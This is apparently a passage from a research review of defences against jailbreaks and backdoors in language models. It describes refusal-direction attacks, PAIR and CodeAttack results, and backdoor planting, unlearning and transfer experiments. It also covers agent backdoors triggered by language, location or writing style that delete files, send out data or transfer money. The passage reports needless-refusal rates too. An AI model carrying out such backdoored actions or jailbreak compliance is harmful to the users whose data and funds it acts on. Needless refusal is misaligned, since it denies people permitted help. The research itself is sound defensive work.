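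The main drawback is that the model became worse at following instructions, roughly in line with the gain in safety. Knowledge scores held up much better. This is unsurprising, since the model receives the same push whether or not a request is harmful, and many jailbreaks are elaborate instructions. The combined measure of ability covers knowledge, instruction following and fluency, so it wouldn't show a rise in needless refusals.

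Assogba and colleagues conclude that the features reflect how jailbreaks work and not just their formatting. The transfer to rewritten requests supports this, and is consistent with Ball and colleagues' finding that a vector from one type of jailbreak can weaken other types. However, the selection method can only detect the effect of text that comes before the request, because attention heads can't attend to later tokens. It would therefore miss the effect of an optimised suffix, and none of the thirteen attacks used one.

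### Adapted attackers and larger models

None of these tests involved an attacker who knew the defence and set out to defeat it. The closest was the SAE trial, where PAIR had up to twenty turns to refine each prompt. Chua and colleagues took their PAIR prompts from a ready-made set, so the prompts couldn't be adapted to HARC's training. Xie and colleagues re-estimated the refusal direction on each defended model and tried several other ways of constructing it, including the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues describe. None of these worked more than 1.3% of the time on Llama-3-8B with DeepRefusal. That is a demanding test of one kind of attack, but they didn't test PAIR. JBShield's record as a monitor suggests that success against ready-made attacks may not last once attackers know how the defence works.

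HARC is the only one of the three with results on much larger models. The average harm score fell from 0.618 to 0.064 in Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 in Qwen-2.5-72B, while average ability changed by about a point or less. Needless refusals increased more than in the small models, with the CoCoNot rate rising from 0.020 to 0.074 in Llama and from 0.027 to 0.148 in Qwen. CodeAttack still scored 0.242 in Llama and 0.438 in Qwen.

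HARC protects only models whose weights stay under the developer's control, since modest further fine-tuning undoes it.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

A defender who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know its trigger and so can't train the model to ignore it. *Backdoor Collapse* describes planting two harmless backdoors and then removing them, in the hope that this also removes the unknown one.

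In the first stage, the defender fine-tunes the model on clean examples and on examples with two new triggers, both leading to the same neutral sentence. An extra loss pulls the two triggers' activity together in the last layer:

loss = planting loss + α × (distance of each trigger's examples from its own average and from the other trigger's average)

Here α is a power of ten that brings the two parts to a similar size. In the second stage, the defender keeps the new triggers in the prompts but trains the model to give normal answers. The table shows average success rates for backdoors triggered by a word, a phrase or a whole paragraph in a sentiment task. Fine-Mixing is a rival method that uses clean weights.

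| Model | Before | Ordinary clean fine-tuning | Fine-Mixing | Planting and removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 27.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 9.4% | 4.4% |

Accuracy on the task stayed within about a point of the original on average, and general knowledge didn't suffer. The method also cut the success rate of backdoors planted by weight editing or through human feedback to at most 8.25%. It also stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse at first and then give a harmful answer, although that test had only 26 examples and some other methods did equally well.

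*Backdoor Collapse* shows that the unknown trigger and the two new ones cluster in the last layer. It attributes this to the new training, which overwrites the answer to the unknown trigger so that all three triggers lead to similar output. Activity that is about to produce the same sentence should look alike in the last layer, so the clustering doesn't necessarily mean that backdoors naturally share features. In a middle layer, the triggers formed no such simple pattern.

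Tests on attention heads also suggest that the defence moved the old backdoor onto a new pathway, which the defender could then remove. In one Qwen model, the layer most important to the original trigger moved from 18 to 4 after the new triggers were planted. Layer 4 was also the most important layer for the new triggers. Disabling a single head in that layer now cut the original trigger's success by 94% on average, compared with 40% before planting.

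### Unlearning one trigger and testing the others

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (June 2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues tested more directly whether removing one backdoor weakens others. They used four pairs of backdoors: switching the output to French or German, making it positive or negative, producing one of two fixed sentences, and changing all letters to upper or lower case. Each trigger was a group of three rare words. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families.

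To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text. In 1% of the passages they inserted the trigger but kept the normal continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a control run of the same training without triggers left the backdoors intact.

Removing one trigger often suppressed others. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German trigger or either letter-case trigger also stopped the French one. Unlearning one of the fixed-sentence triggers left the French trigger almost unaffected, and the fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other kinds. In Gaperon-8B, unlearning either of the language triggers planted in pretraining removed the other. It also weakened the lower-case trigger that the researchers had added later, so the effect can cross between stages of training.

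Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing how each removal changes the model. For every attention head and MLP, they measure how far activity on triggered prompts moves during training, then calculate

distance = sum over components of |shift from the other removal − shift from direct removal|

Suppose directly removing the French backdoor shifts two components by 0.6 and 0.2. If another removal shifts them by 0.5 and 0.1, the differences add up to a distance of 0.2. If it shifts them by 0.1 and 0, the distance is 0.7. The French backdoor tended to be weaker after removals with a smaller distance, and the same was true of the other backdoors. The rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success was about 0.7 in the Gaperon models and about 0.9 in the other models.

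The correlation does not establish that a small distance causes suppression, because the small distance may instead be a result of it. The researchers measure activity on prompts that contain the target trigger. Once that trigger stops working, for whatever reason, the model will process those prompts much as it does after direct removal. The measure also compares only the size of each shift, so two removals could move a component equally far in different directions and still have a distance of zero.

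The model may have learned to ignore any group of three odd words, which would be a simpler explanation for some of the transfer, since the triggers share that form. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this and replaced the positive-tone trigger with a row of owl emoji. Unlearning the French trigger then had little effect on the emoji trigger, but unlearning the emoji trigger noticeably weakened the French one. They point out that this pair may have been a poor choice for showing transfer.

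One proposal is for developers to plant and then remove their own backdoors, as a kind of vaccination. Planting the backdoors reduced the model's ability, but removing them had almost no further effect. Qwen3-8B's knowledge score fell from 74.7 to 70.0 during planting and hardly changed afterwards. The control model's score fell about as far, so the loss comes from the extra training on web text rather than the backdoors, but a defender who used the same procedure would still incur it.

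### Backdoors in agents

A backdoored agent can do more damage than a backdoored chatbot because it acts through tools. In August 2026, Huang, Puri and colleagues planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B and then tried to remove them, using simulated office, banking and everyday tasks (*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*). The triggers were a location, a range of internet addresses, a language or a formal writing style. The planted actions included deleting files, sending data out and transferring money.

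In 115 experiments, they installed one backdoor and then planted a second, known one on top. Planting alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. About 15% survived unchanged and 10% survived partly. In the remaining 19%, the original trigger set off the new backdoor's action instead of its own, which supports the idea that an old trigger can move onto a new pathway. A defender who stopped after planting could leave the model with a trigger that still works but causes a different action.

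Unlearning the known backdoor then removed most of the original backdoors that had survived. When the researchers trained the agent to carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. When they trained it to announce the known trigger and decline the harmful action, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18. The first kind of training also lowered success on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points, which matters because the agent completed only 50% to 69% of them before any fine-tuning.

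An original backdoor never survived unchanged when the second backdoor's trigger was of the same type, such as when both triggers were languages. But the researchers had trained the agent to write a set phrase whenever it recognised a trigger, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. Training in the second backdoor could therefore change which action followed that phrase. A real attacker has no reason to make a model write such a phrase, so this result may not hold outside the experiment.

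Planting several backdoors together made them harder to remove. The second backdoor erased only about 36% of them, although unlearning that second backdoor afterwards brought 19 of 21 below 5%. A model could also lose the harmful action but still recognise the trigger to some extent. When Huang and colleagues translated the middle layers' activity in one cleaned model into likely output words, they still found words related to the original trigger. This remaining recognition matters less if it no longer leads to the action, but it might make the backdoor easier to restore.

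### What removal of unknown triggers implies

If removing a known backdoor also removes an unknown one, the two may share internal features. But the planting methods can work without shared features, because new training can overwrite the old trigger's output or take over its pathway. Both *Backdoor Collapse* and the agent experiments show signs of this. A shared pathway found after the defence may therefore not have existed before it.

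Bouger and colleagues' results are better evidence for shared features because their removal stage adds no new behaviour. But they planted most of their backdoors together in one short training run, which may have encouraged sharing, and the triggers looked alike. The fixed-sentence backdoors also behaved differently from the one in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, where turning down a single feature stopped both a fixed sentence and harmful compliance. The overlap between backdoors therefore seems to depend on how they were planted.

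Tests of these removal methods have also been narrow. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and Bouger and colleagues' backdoors didn't involve refusal. A more informative experiment would use separate training runs to plant different kinds of triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests, unlearn one, and test both the other triggers and ordinary jailbreaks. If unlearning one trigger also made the model harder to jailbreak than a control with the same amount of safety training, that would be evidence that backdoors and jailbreaks share a mechanism.

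Bouger and colleagues warn that attackers can adapt to these defences too, for instance by designing backdoors whose removal requires unusual changes to the model. In November 2026, researchers reported a backdoor that withstood all seven defences they tried.
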